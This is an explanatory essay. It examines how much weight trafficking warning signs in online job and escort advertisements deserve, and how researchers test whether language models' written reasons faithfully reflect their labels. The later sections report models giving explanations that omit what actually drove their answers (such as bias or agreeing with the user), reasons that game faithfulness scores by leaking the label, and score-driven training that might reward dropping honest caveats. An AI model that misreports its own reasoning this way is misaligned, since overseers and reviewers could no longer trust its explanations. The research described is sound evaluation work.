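A ratio above 1 makes RISKY more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. The final probability also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all advertisements that are risky. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p ÷ (1 − p):

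odds given the cue = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

To check their labels, Zhou and colleagues had coders read 420 advertisements and look for signs that earlier research links to trafficking, such as vague duties, promises of high pay and requests to make contact off the platform. The coders found at least one sign in 239 of 250 risky advertisements and in 9 of 170 safe ones. The likelihood ratio for having at least one sign is therefore 0.956 ÷ 0.053, or about 18.

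Risky advertisements make up 3.3% of the dataset. Out of 10,000 advertisements, about 330 would be risky, and 315 of those would show a sign. About 512 of the 9,670 safe ones would also show a sign. An advertisement with a sign therefore has about a 38% chance of being risky (315 ÷ 827). The sign raises the probability more than tenfold, but the advertisement is still more likely to be safe.

The same sign looks much stronger in a sample with more risky advertisements. Zhou and colleagues trained their classifiers on samples in which 20% or 50% of the advertisements were risky. An advertisement with the sign would have an 82% chance of being risky at the 20% share and a 95% chance at the 50% share. An analyst who learned to weigh warning signs from such a sample would trust them far too much on a live job board.

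Even 38% is probably too high. The researchers started with 1,605 risky advertisements, then searched for more pages with the same phone numbers, which brought the total to 2,816. The 3.3% includes these extra pages. Without them, the share is about 1.9% and the probability falls to 26%. The ratio of 18 is also uncertain because it is based on only nine safe advertisements with a sign. The 95% confidence interval for the share of safe advertisements with a sign is about 3% to 10%, so the ratio could be from about 10 to 34.

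How much a sign shows also depends on what coders count as one. *"Spotting the Signs" of Trafficking Recruitment Online* (Volodko, Cockbain and Kleinberg, 2020), which Zhou and colleagues cite for their signs, examined 430 advertisements on a Lithuanian website for people seeking work abroad and found at least one indicator in 98.4% of them. Nobody knows how many of those jobs involved trafficking, but it is hard to believe that most did. If safe advertisements showed a sign that often, the likelihood ratio would be 0.956 ÷ 0.984, just under 1, and finding a sign would not help a reviewer tell risky advertisements from safe ones. However, the two job markets differ, and one set of coders may have applied the signs much more strictly than the other. Zhou and colleagues also don't mention whether their coders knew the labels. Knowing them could have made signs easier to find in the risky group.

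The ratio of 18 also applies to the whole list of signs. It doesn't support a reason that cites only vague duties, because nobody counted how often vague duties alone appeared in each group.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1973 that people often neglect base rates when they have a suggestive description. *CogBias* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which GPT-4 did so about as often as people. But in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models deciding whether to convict a defendant came fairly close to Bayesian updating by default. They still deviated from it in predictable ways, even when told to follow it, and smaller models did worse. Neither prompt in the job-advertisement study mentions how rare risky advertisements are, so a model could apply that base rate only if it had learned it from another source.

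### What the RISKY label records

The 38% in the worked example is based on labels that depend on where phone numbers appeared online, so it is not the chance that someone was trafficked. Zhou and colleagues started from 96 advertisements on Craigslist and found ten job boards in Chinese and Russian, plus one escort website, that carried the same advertisements or phone numbers. They collected the phone numbers on those sites, searched Google for each one, and sorted the resulting websites by type. They labelled a job advertisement risky if its number appeared on an escort website and safe otherwise.

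Investigators do use shared phone numbers as leads, but the label is a proxy that can mark legitimate jobs as risky and traffickers' jobs as safe. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a legitimate business may use one number for several purposes. A trafficker who recruits farm workers and never advertises escorts would count as safe, as would anyone who gives an email address instead of a phone number. The model's reason for calling the cosmetics-shop job SAFE treated its phone number as mildly reassuring, although under this labelling rule only an advertisement with a phone number can be risky.

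The label depends on where else an advertisement's phone number appears, which the model can't learn from the text. A reason based on the text can therefore only name features that tend to accompany numbers that lead to the label, and some of these have little to do with how an employer treats workers.

Massage work is the clearest case. When Zhou and colleagues applied their trained classifier to a larger collection, it marked 9,558 of 16,041 massage advertisements as risky. If this count by industry covers the same 164,428 advertisements as their breakdown by location, massage jobs make up 87% of the risky group and 4% of the safe group, a likelihood ratio of about 20. By this measure, "the job is in massage" supports a RISKY label as strongly as the coders' entire list of signs. "The job is in Pennsylvania" supports it even more strongly, with 423 of 633 advertisements marked risky and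 a ratio of about 28. The researchers suggest that few legitimate recruiters use these boards in such states. Both features would help a model match the labels, but neither is evidence that a particular employer exploits anyone.

### Escort advertisements with known outcomes

A better test uses advertisements from cases where the outcome is known, but most of the usual warning signs were never tested this way. Police Chief Magazine's *Debunking Conventional Wisdom* explains that many came from bodies such as the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, and that later studies cited them as definitive although nobody had tested them against cases without trafficking. The few-shot prompt in the job-advertisement study takes its rules from the same UN office's guidelines, so an untested sign can pass from a guideline into a prompt and then into a model's reasons.

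Lugo-Graulich (2022), in *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads*, reports the most thorough test. The research team obtained closed cases from police and prosecutors and judged from the files whether each met the US federal definition of sex trafficking, which requires force, fraud or coercion, or a person under 18. Charges and convictions did not determine this judgment, because prosecutors often accept a plea to a lesser offense. The main set contained 1,263 escort advertisements from four states, of which 964 belonged to trafficking cases, 108 did not, and 191 were unclear from the files. The team examined more than 250 features and formally tested 27 candidate indicators.

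Each likelihood ratio in the table is the first percentage divided by the second. The adjusted odds ratio is the factor by which a cue multiplies the odds of trafficking when the other cues in the statistical model stay the same. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Cue | Trafficking | Not trafficking | Likelihood ratio | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscured phone number | 20.4% | 3.7% | 5.5 | 12.7* |
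| Ethnicity of the person advertised | 33.3% | 11.1% | 3.0 | 6.5* |
| Assurances of trustworthiness | 25.9% | 18.5% | 1.4 | 5.7* |
| Language suggesting youth | 42.6% | 34.3% | 1.2 | 5.8* |
| Screening of clients | 35.4% | 35.2% | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Stated age under 23 | 62.5% | 75.0% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Available at all hours | 10.9% | 15.7% | 0.7 | 0.08* |
| Movement, such as "back in town" | 34.3% | 61.1% | 0.6 | 0.3* |

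Four cues predicted trafficking: an obscured phone number (for example, one with emojis between the digits), a stated ethnicity, assurances such as "100% independent", and language suggesting youth. The National Institute of Justice's *Unconventional Wisdom* (2024), a summary from the agency that funded the work, reports that obscuring the number made trafficking almost 12 times more likely. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, whose standard error implies a 95% interval from about 2 to 79. A reviewer who knows only that the number is obscured should use the likelihood ratio of 5.5, which is also uncertain because it depends on four advertisements (3.7% of 108).

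Most of the other ratios are too close to 1 to support a confident reason. If 5% of escort advertisements involved trafficking (an illustrative figure), an obscured phone number would raise the probability to about 22% and youthful language to 6%, while movement language would lower it to 3%.

Client screening appeared in 35% of both the trafficked and non-trafficked groups, so it does not help distinguish them. Police and survivors' groups commonly believe that traffickers screen clients on behalf of their victims, while sex workers who were not trafficked told the researchers that they screen clients for their own safety. A language model could write a convincing explanation based on either account.

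Movement language appeared more often in advertisements without trafficking, although investigators had taken it as a sign that someone was moving victims around. The phrase "new in town" appeared in about 7% of advertisements in each group. It made up a larger share of the movement phrases in trafficking advertisements (25%, compared with 11% in the others) because those advertisements contained far fewer movement phrases overall.

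Investigators also repeatedly told the researchers that they look first for a person who appears young in the photographs. Among advertisements with pictures, such a person appeared in 9% of the trafficking advertisements and 26% of those from cases without trafficking. The 26% is five of only 19 advertisements, so it is weak evidence that a young appearance makes trafficking less likely, but the figures don't support the investigators' practice.

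The ratios also change with the type of advertisement. Among 323 massage advertisements, a stated ethnicity was slightly less common in trafficking cases than in the rest (44% versus 49%), and an obscured phone number was about equally common in both groups. Assurances of trustworthiness, a weak cue in the main set, appeared in 31% of the trafficking advertisements and only 2% of the rest. A model that learned its cues from escort advertisements could therefore write reasons that overstate or understate the strength of cues in massage advertisements.

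Police had investigated every case in the main set, and they often choose advertisements to investigate because of youthful language, so Lugo-Graulich advises caution about that predictor. The comparison advertisements came up in an investigation and turned out not to involve trafficking, so the ratios may differ for the much larger number of advertisements that never attracted attention.

### Can an advertisement show trafficking at all?

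Some evidence suggests that inferring trafficking from an advertisement is a mistake in principle, whatever the cue. Trafficking is something done to a worker, which the advertisement does not describe. In one case that Lugo-Graulich recounts, a man controlled a trafficking victim's earnings, and two women who were not trafficked also worked for him. The researchers had all 46 advertisements and could not tell which ones were for the victim. Advertisers also copy each other's wording and use photographs of other people.

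Another difficulty is that many advertisements have some warning sign. In a study by the Cardiff criminologist Luca Giommoni and a colleague, 81% of advertisements for sexual services had at least one indicator of trafficking, but only 1.7% had three or more. The researchers proposed counting indicators to pick out suspicious cases quickly, then using more comprehensive and accurate tools to establish whether trafficking was taking place. This limit is sensible, but even the quick screen needs to be checked against known outcomes. A count of three shows that an advertisement is unusual, but the results for movement language show that an unusual number of supposed warning signs may not make trafficking any more likely.

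The best reply comes from the verified cases in *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (Siraj, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 464 job advertisements supplied by anti-slavery organisations in Britain, Nepal and Bangladesh. A victim had answered each of the 164 deceptive advertisements and ended up in conditions that met the International Labour Organization's indicators of forced labour. Experts at the charities had vetted the employers behind the other 300.

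The text and pictures were very informative about these outcomes. Of 93 advertisements, 33 were deceptive, and the researchers simulated an analyst with time to review only 33. The analyst found 30 of the deceptive ones when a trained model chose which to review, and 16 when the advertisements were ranked by their number of warning signs. Reviewing in random order would uncover about 12. The advertisements therefore contained evidence of forced labour, but counting warning signs captured little of it.

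Some familiar warning signs were less common in deceptive advertisements than in legitimate ones. Urgent language appeared in 27% of deceptive advertisements and 38% of legitimate ones, and words about money in 48% and 68%, so both have likelihood ratios of about 0.7. Spelling mistakes did not differ significantly between the groups. The strongest single feature was a readability score based on word and sentence length, and the deceptive advertisements used simpler vocabulary. The reason given for the Freedom Machines label relied partly on urgency and high earnings. The result for urgency is direct evidence against that part of the reason. The ratio for words about money doesn't apply directly to the earnings part, because an offer of $500 a day is more specific than a mention of money.

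Visa sponsorship may be a weaker cue for deception than its frequency in the data suggests. It appeared in 48.8% of deceptive advertisements and 3.7% of legitimate ones, a ratio of 13. Siraj and colleagues state that they matched the two groups by industry and route, but they attribute the gap to legitimate employers hardly ever mentioning visas when advertising domestic jobs. The cue may therefore partly separate jobs abroad from domestic jobs. If a third of genuine advertisements for work abroad mentioned visas, the ratio on a job board for migrants would be about 1.5. Drawing the legitimate advertisements from vetted employers may also make the task look easier than it is, because small firms with little money may write as plainly as deceptive recruiters.

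Low base rates limit strong classifiers too. With all features included, the best model caught 28 of the 33 deceptive test advertisements and wrongly flagged one of the 60 legitimate ones, a likelihood ratio of about 51. More than a third of the test advertisements were deceptive. If the model had the same error rates on a job board where 1% of advertisements were deceptive, only about a third of the advertisements it flagged would be deceptive.

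Verified cases show that advertisements can contain evidence of trafficking, but not that an advertisement alone can establish it. The National Institute of Justice likewise holds that indicators in escort advertisements can generate leads, but that investigators must find corroborating evidence.

### Faithful reports of poor evidence

A faithful reason can still cite poor evidence, like the web address in a genuine parcel notice. Siraj and colleagues built a tool that lists the five features contributing most to each advertisement's risk score, using SHAP, a method that divides a score among the features behind it. Across the test advertisements, the fourth most influential feature was the average amount of red in the picture. If the tool listed this feature, the explanation would be faithful to the score. The researchers suggest that recruiters may use templates in warning colours, but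 redness is plainly poor evidence of forced labour.

The same can happen with written reasons. Suppose a model marks massage jobs RISKY and all other jobs SAFE, and writes, "This is a massage job, and massage work is often linked to trafficking." The reason is faithful, but the model would flag every massage business on the site, including honest ones. Zhou and colleagues warn that false alarms may disproportionately affect already stigmatized trades.

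The blunt wording at least lets the team find and correct the rule, which a more polished reason, such as "names no employer and offers unusually high pay", would hide.

Faithfulness tests are not designed to catch weak evidence. The reason that cites massage would pass a changed-input test, because removing the cue changes the label. Log-odds scores for reasons measure how strongly a reason favours one label over another by the model's own estimate, which may be wrong. Checking whether a cue deserves its weight requires counting how often it appears in advertisements with known outcomes.

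Long reasons also present several related cues as if each added independent weight, so a reason with five bullet points may contain only one or two separate pieces of evidence. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the cues are independent within each group. If an obscured phone number and a stated ethnicity met that condition, the data from Lugo-Graulich would give them a combined ratio of 5.5 × 3.0, or about 16. But an advertisement that mentions visa sponsorship will often mention a work permit too, and the second mention then adds little.

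### What a proportionate reason would state

A proportionate reason claims no more for a cue than the comparison with ordinary advertisements supports. For the Freedom Machines posting, it might read:

> The posting promises $500 to $900 a day and hardly describes the work, but many ordinary sales pitches do the same. Nothing in the text points to force, debt or control over workers. It would help to check who runs the website.

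This version keeps the details that led the model to flag the posting and drops the claim about trafficking strategy. It might also lead a reviewer to question the label, since the posting looks more like a dubious business scheme than recruitment for forced labour.

Where a team has measured a cue, the reason can include the result. One of the risky examples from Zhou and colleagues is a short advertisement for masseuses in Atlanta that offers a monthly income of more than $12,000, a single room and a phone number. A reason for that label could be:

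> The posting offers very high pay and lists a phone number but no employer's name. On these boards, roughly 26% to 38% of postings with at least one warning sign share a phone number with an escort site. The text does not show whether anyone is being exploited.

The second sentence states what the label records and how uncertain it is. The model should take the figures from the team's own counts. If nobody has counted, the reason should state that the cue's strength is unknown.

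Telling a model to be careful will probably fix only part of the problem. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) examined models' written explanations of three days of people's sensor data. Under an open prompt, the models inferred a psychological state, a condition or a risk to wellbeing without adequate support at rates of about 0.17 to 0.22. Prompts that limited what the models could claim reduced these inferences and unsupported causal claims fairly consistently, but affected overconfident wording less consistently. A fraud model under similar instructions might stop writing that an advertiser preys on desperate people but still write that the posting "strongly indicates" trafficking. The team could reserve "strongly" for cues whose measured likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed threshold, and have a program reject the word anywhere else.

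## Testing whether a reason supports its label over the opposite label

Zhao and Daumé show two explanations that GPT-4 wrote for the same hotel review, one treating it as truthful and the other as deceptive. Both relied on the reviewer's positive language. Each looks reasonable alone, since happy guests and people who fake reviews both write enthusiastically. But if positive language counts equally for both labels, it can't explain why a model chose one over the other.

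They base their test on the premise that a faithful reason has to favour the model's label over the opposite label, a requirement they take from Tim Miller's 2019 survey of how people explain things. They call a reason that fails this requirement inconsistent. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

### How the score works

The tester shows a model a text and records the probability of the label it chooses. The model then writes a reason for that label. Finally, the tester shows the model the text again with the reason after it, and records the label's probability a second time. The score is the change in log-odds:

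score = log [P(label | text, reason) ÷ P(opposite | text, reason)] − log [P(label | text) ÷ P(opposite | text)]

Suppose the probability of "deceptive" is 0.9 before the model reads its reason and 0.8 afterwards. The odds fall from 9 to 4, so the score, using natural logarithms, is 1.39 − 2.20, or −0.81. The label is still "deceptive", but the reason made it less likely.

| Probability before | Probability after | Odds | Score |
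|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 9 → 4 | −0.81 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.5 → 4 | +0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 9 → 99 | +2.40 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 999 → 99 | −2.31 |

The log scale magnifies small changes near certainty. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 looks negligible, but it divides the odds by ten.

The score adapts the weight of evidence, a measure that the statistician I. J. Good popularised. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the score calculates that ratio from the model's own probabilities instead of counts of real cases.

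Zhao and Daumé count a reason as consistent if it scores above 2 and inconsistent if it scores below 0, which leaves the reasons in between unclassified. A score of 2 means that the reason multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The cut-off of 2 is Good's rule of thumb, and Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, mention it only as a possible way to choose which features to display to a user. Nobody has shown that it separates faithful reasons from unfaithful ones.

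A tester can also score a long reason sentence by sentence, because weights of evidence are additive. If the probability of RISKY rises from 0.70 to 0.90 after the first sentence and falls to 0.85 after the second, the sentences score +1.35 and −0.46, and the whole reason scores +0.89. The order of the sentences can change their individual scores.

### Why the score uses label probabilities

Zhao and Daumé first define the score in another way, by comparing how likely the model is to write the same reason for each label:

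score = log [P(reason | text, label) ÷ P(reason | text, opposite)]

This version fits the hotel example best. If GPT-4 is equally likely to write about positive language given either label, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. By Bayes' rule, the two versions are equal if the model's probabilities are coherent.

The experiments used label probabilities partly because a model can estimate the probability of one of two labels more reliably than the probability of a whole passage, which is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Another problem is that a passage's probability depends on its length. For example, if every token is 5% more likely under one label than under the other, a 20-token reason scores 0.98 and a 60-token reason scores 2.93, although the longer reason is no more convincing per token.

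Real models are only partly coherent, so the choice of version matters. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) computed both quantities for models from five families, using short statements as evidence about topics such as someone's favourite novelist. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the two quantities had a correlation of 0.74 and pointed in the same direction in about 75% of cases. In the other quarter, the evidence would support a conclusion under one version and count against it under the other. The label odds also moved less than half as far as the wording implied. These models had no chat training and the evidence did not consist of reasons for labels, so the disagreement on fraud reasons could be larger or smaller. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that newer models still depart from Bayes' rule, though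 much less when they can reason before giving probabilities.

The hotel example and the published scores therefore measure slightly different things. In the label version, a reason's score for "truthful" is the negative of its score for "deceptive", so no reason can support both. A model could write the same sentence for either label and still get a positive score for the label it chose.

### Results on fake reviews

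Zhao and Daumé used 1,600 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and 2,000 product reviews from Amazon, half of them truthful and half deceptive. They tested the open models Mistral (7 billion parameters), Yi-1.5 (9 billion) and Llama-2 (13 billion). The pretrained models did little better than guessing, so the researchers trained them on labelled reviews until they reached F1 scores of 94% on the hotel reviews and 93% on the product reviews. Each model then labelled reviews it had not trained on and explained its labels, with one GPT-4 explanation of each label as a guide.

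Most of these reasons scored below 0: 85.6% for Mistral, 75.4% for Llama-2 and 61.7% for Yi-1.5. Wrong labels can account for only a few of these low scores, because only about 6% or 7% of the labels in the review experiment can have been wrong. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) found, however, that reasons for wrong labels cite more words that point to the opposite label.

*SMARTER* (2025), which covers labels for toxic posts, reports almost the reverse result using a different measure. GPT-4o-mini judged more than 96% of the explanations logically consistent with their labels. The tasks and models also differ, but the choice of measure matters because an explanation can be consistent with its label without making the model more likely to choose it. For example, "The post insults a group, so it is toxic" is consistent with its label even if adding it to the prompt does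 not raise the model's odds of choosing "toxic".

The scores also vary with the wording of the prompt. Zhao and Daumé scored the same reasons with three prompts and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

They call the scores relatively robust, but the correlations between prompts ranged from about 0.27, for Mistral, to about 0.56. The two prompts give opposite rankings for more than a third of pairs of reasons at the lowest correlation, and for more than a fifth at the highest. Rankings also can't show whether a new prompt raises or lowers all the scores together, which would change the share below 0.

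### Training a model on the score

The researchers then used the score to train the models to write better reasons. For every training review, they sampled 80 reasons, scored them, and paired some of the highest-scoring with some of the lowest-scoring. For hotel reviews, each pair had one reason that scored above 0 and one that scored below. They dropped this condition for Amazon reviews because many reasons for "deceptive" scored low.

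They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better reason in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the model before this training. It increases the margin:

log [P_new(better) ÷ P_old(better)] − log [P_new(worse) ÷ P_old(worse)]

To test whether the new reasons were also more faithful, they trained a second "student" model on a few of the first model's labels and reasons, then measured how well it predicted the first model's other labels. They expected a faithful reason to help an observer predict the model.

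| Model and reviews | Average score before | Average score after | Student F1 before | Student F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, hotels | −5.6 | −0.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama-2, hotels | −3.9 | 2.7 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Yi-1.5, hotels | 1.3 | 5.1 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, Amazon | −6.5 | −3.7 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Llama-2, Amazon | −4.4 | −1.8 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Yi-1.5, Amazon | −1.7 | 0.1 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

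Every average score rose. Zhao and Daumé describe this as a gain in consistency of 43.1% to 292.3%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because each is the gain divided by the size of the starting average. Yi-1.5 rose 3.8 points from a start of 1.3, which gives the 292.3%. Llama-2 rose more, by 6.6 points, but its gain is only 169% because it started further from zero. After training, two of the six averages are above 2 and three are still below 0.

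The gain on the faithfulness proxy is smaller, at 1.5 to 9.7 points of F1, and does not closely track the gain in consistency. Yi-1.5 on Amazon reviews had the smallest rise in consistency, 1.8 points, but the largest on the proxy, 9.7 points. The 9.7-point rise is uncertain because it averages a gain of 13.9 points when the student learned from ten examples, with very wide error margins, and 5.5 points when it learned from twenty.

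### Why the scores are so low

An average score of −5.6 divides the odds of the label by about 270. A label that started at a probability of 0.9 would fall to about 0.03, so the model's own reason would reverse its answer, but a label that started at 0.999 would fall only to about 0.79. Zhao and Daumé don't report the starting probabilities, but they trained the models for 20 passes over about a thousand reviews, which tends to make a classifier extremely confident.

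The models had also learned to label reviews with no text after them. Adding an "Analysis" section makes the prompt unlike anything in that training, and this alone could pull an extreme probability back towards the middle, whatever the reason contains. Consistent with this, even the best of Mistral's sampled reasons for each hotel review scored −2.1 on average. Either Mistral almost never writes a reason that supports its label, or extra text of any kind lowers its confidence.

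A control would separate these explanations, and Zhao and Daumé report none. A tester could score an irrelevant passage of the same length and subtract the result:

adjusted score = score of the reason − score of the irrelevant passage

If the reason scores −2 and the irrelevant passage scores −3, the reason supports the label. Without this correction, the 62% to 86% figures may overstate how many reasons are inconsistent. The gains from preference training are more reliable, because a fixed penalty for extra text would lower the averages before and after training by the same amount.

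*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) used this kind of control in a related test. Open models chose between candidates, such as films whose directors had died at different times, and named a fact missing from the profile of a candidate they had rejected. Rastogi then inserted a sentence that supplied the fact. In one of three set-ups, the models switched to the rejected candidate significantly more often with this sentence than with an irrelevant one of similar length. In the other two, the difference was not significant.

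The same experiments give another reason to be cautious about label probabilities. Rastogi recorded both the choice the model wrote out and the probability of each option when the model was forced to answer in one token. When he compared the effects of inserting the same sentence in two different profiles, the two measures showed differences in opposite directions in four of six comparisons. They showed differences in the same direction in all six comparisons between relevant and irrelevant sentences, which are closer to what the support score requires.

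### Reasons that pass without being faithful

The easiest way to raise the score is to state the label. "This review is deceptive" gives no reason, but a model that reads it will probably give "deceptive" a higher probability. *RORA* (2024) calls this label leakage and describes how it inflates measures of reason quality. *REV* (2022) describes an older remedy, which scores leaking and non-leaking reasons separately and averages the two groups' scores.

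Preference training could reward reasons that leak the label. Zhao and Daumé print two pairs of reasons from before and after training, and in both pairs only the reason from after training opens by naming the label. Two examples are too few to show how common this is. Removing the sentences that name the label and scoring the reasons again would show how much of the gain from training depends on them.

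One of these pairs concerns a complaint about a cramped hotel room. The earlier reason for "truthful" scored −2.7 and cited the reviewer's mention of a better hotel, which the models also give as a sign of deception. But the worked example in the prompt uses the same cue as a sign of truthfulness, in nearly the same words, so the model probably copied it. The later reason scored 2.0, although it misquotes the review, turning a remark about the "view" into one about a "gift". The score doesn't penalise invented details, so for the Northgate message, "full of spelling mistakes" might raise the odds of SCAM considerably even if the message has none.

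Even a grounded reason can support the label without having produced it. The models in these experiments wrote their reasons after their labels, so the labels could shape the reasons. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that models acting as judges substantially rewrote their explanations when shown a label, even when their verdict stayed the same. In the Northgate example, the reason about pressure tactics would pass this test if the model treats pressure as a sign of fraud, even though the web address determined the label.

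The score is better evidence of what caused the label when the model writes its reason first, because it then estimates how much the reason moved the label. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of choices. The score still doesn't show which parts of the input led the model to write that reason.

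The model also judges its own reasons. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) found that models tend to prefer explanations they wrote themselves, which would raise the scores. This bias makes the low scores more striking but weakens the evidence from preference training, because the same model ranked the training pairs and scored the results. Using a different judge would not solve the problem, because another model can estimate whether a reason is persuasive in general, but the test is about what this particular model treats as support.

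### Faithful reasons that fail

Whether consistency is necessary for faithfulness depends on how it is measured. The crude Northgate model labels a message SCAM if it contains a web address, so the reason "the message contains a web address" is perfectly faithful. But the model already used the address when it processed the message, so repeating that fact doesn't change the odds. The reason therefore scores 0, below the threshold of 2, and a small disturbance from the prompt could make the score negative.

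An honest qualification can also lower the score. The proportionate reason for the Freedom Machines posting includes the caveat that many ordinary sales pitches promise high pay, and this caveat would probably reduce the model's odds of RISKY. An overstated claim such as "The promised earnings prove that this is trafficking" would probably raise them. Training a model on this score alone might therefore teach it to drop honest qualifications and overstate weak cues.

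A cue that supports different labels in different texts is less of a problem. Positive language might suggest deception in a review with no details and honesty in one that also lists complaints. Because the model's input includes the whole review as well as the reason, the score can be positive in both cases. A reason that mentions only "positive language" is still incomplete, because it leaves out the context that determines which label the cue supports.

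### Evidence from newer models

The three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so we can't assume the 62% to 86% range applies to the models a fraud team would use in late 2026. No one seems to have directly replicated the score on current models.

*What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath) describes the closest newer test. A model explains an output, writes other inputs that could have the same explanation, and then processes those inputs. If the explanation is sufficient, the new outputs should match the original one. For example, suppose a model labels a posting RISKY because of "high pay and vague duties", then writes ten other postings that fit this description and labels five of them SAFE. The original label must have depended on something the reason leaves out.

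Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were insufficient even though the models chose the alternative inputs themselves, and that larger or more capable models did no better. They also proved that an explanation can be sufficient for one collection of inputs and insufficient for another unless it fully determines the output. A reason that is sufficient for phishing emails might therefore be insufficient for job advertisements. Sufficiency is a stricter requirement than favouring one label over the other, so these findings don't show that current models would fail Zhao and Daumé's test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports more favourable results on how well newer models' reasons predict their behaviour.

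The original test is difficult to run on a closed commercial model because it requires label probabilities, which some providers don't release. A team could instead run each prompt many times and count the labels, but this works poorly when the model gives one label a probability close to 1. If all 100 runs return SCAM both with and without the reason, the counts can't distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.999, a difference of 2.3 points on the score.

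## Testing reasons by changing the input

Suppose a model labels an advertisement for masseuses RISKY and gives unclear pay as its reason. If unclear pay affected the label, the probability of RISKY should fall when a tester adds a monthly wage to the advertisement and runs the model again. The tester can also change something the reason leaves out, such as the type of work, and see whether the label changes. This test is more direct than the support score because it doesn't rely on the model to judge its own reason. It also works on closed commercial models, since the tester can estimate each label's probability from repeated runs.

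Each change has one of four results, which Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use to define a faithful reason:

| | The reason mentions the thing changed | The reason does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The label moves | Fits a faithful reason | The reason omits an influence |
| The label stays | The reason cites something that made no difference | Fits a faithful reason |

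Either mismatch can mislead a reviewer. Leaving out a detail that influenced the label can hide a rule such as "massage work is risky", and reviewers waste time when they check cited details that had no effect on the label.

If the tester inserts something new, the reason to check is the one given for the changed text, since the original reason could not have mentioned the insertion, but if the tester deletes something, the reason to check is the original one. The prompt should request a reason in both runs. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking for an explanation can lower a model's accuracy, so a tester who asks for a reason in only one run will partly measure the effect of asking.

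### From planted biases to inserted words

Turpin and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They took ambiguous questions about two people from a social bias benchmark and added weak evidence that made one person or the other a slightly more plausible answer. Some of the models' explanations cited this evidence without mentioning the influence of stereotypes on the answer. Others didn't mention the models' tendency to agree with the user's suggestion. Each test targeted a specific bias, so the researchers had to know what they were looking for.

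Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, automated the search. In one task, a model had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Given a sentence about a man in a black suit, it judged that "A tall person in a suit" was neither implied nor contradicted. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the model sensibly changed its prediction to contradiction, but its new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour.

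The researchers looked for words that changed the prediction by trying random adjectives and adverbs and by training a second model to propose insertions. For one set-up on the sentence pairs, the search changed the prediction in 67% of cases, and the explanation left out the inserted words in 55% of those. Multiplying the two shares gives 37% unfaithful explanations. The highest figure, on common-sense questions, was 59%. But a longer search finds more insertions that change the prediction, so the figure can rise even if the explanations stay the same. The researchers warn against reading it as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, a 2025 comparison of such tests, notes that the model that proposes insertions has to be rebuilt for every pairing of tested model and dataset.

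A model can also beat this test without being faithful. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, note that an explanation that repeats the whole input will always mention the inserted word. They also object to counting only changes of label. A shift in the probability of RISKY from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the label, while a shift from 0.01 to 0.49 does not, although it is 24 times as large. They therefore measure the total variation distance:

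distance = ½ × sum over labels of |P(label | changed text) − P(label | original text)|

With two labels, this distance is the change in the probability of either one. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A model can no longer raise its score by repeating the whole input, because an explanation that mentions every word doesn't show which ones mattered.

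The two scores can conflict sharply. Siegel and colleagues ran both tests on three Llama 2 models. On common-sense questions, the older test found omissions in only 24% to 32% of the cases where the prediction changed, the best result of any task. But the correlations were only 0.04 to 0.08, because the explanations were wordy and mentioned most insertions whether or not they had any effect. A fraud reason with ten bullet points would score well on the older test for the same reason. On the sentence pairs, the correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.41, and the largest model scored highest.

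Putting the reason before the label had no consistent effect. Explanations written after the label scored higher for all three models on the sentence pairs, but explanations written before it scored higher on a task about spotting nonsensical sentences.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues extended the work to 75 models in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025). One of their examples shows why a tester can't rely on intuition to choose the edits. Qwen2.5-72B read about an older man sweeping the ground near a building and labelled the claim that he was outdoors "neutral", with 99.8% probability. When the building was described as "greyish", the model labelled the claim as implied, with 93.8% probability. In its explanation, it cited the sweeping and not the colour.

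They also found that a simpler score, based only on changes of label, tracks the probability-based one closely. This version, phi, is easier to run on closed models, but it depends heavily on how many edits change the label:

phi = √k × (h − f) ÷ √[(hk + f) × ((1 − h)k + 1 − f)]

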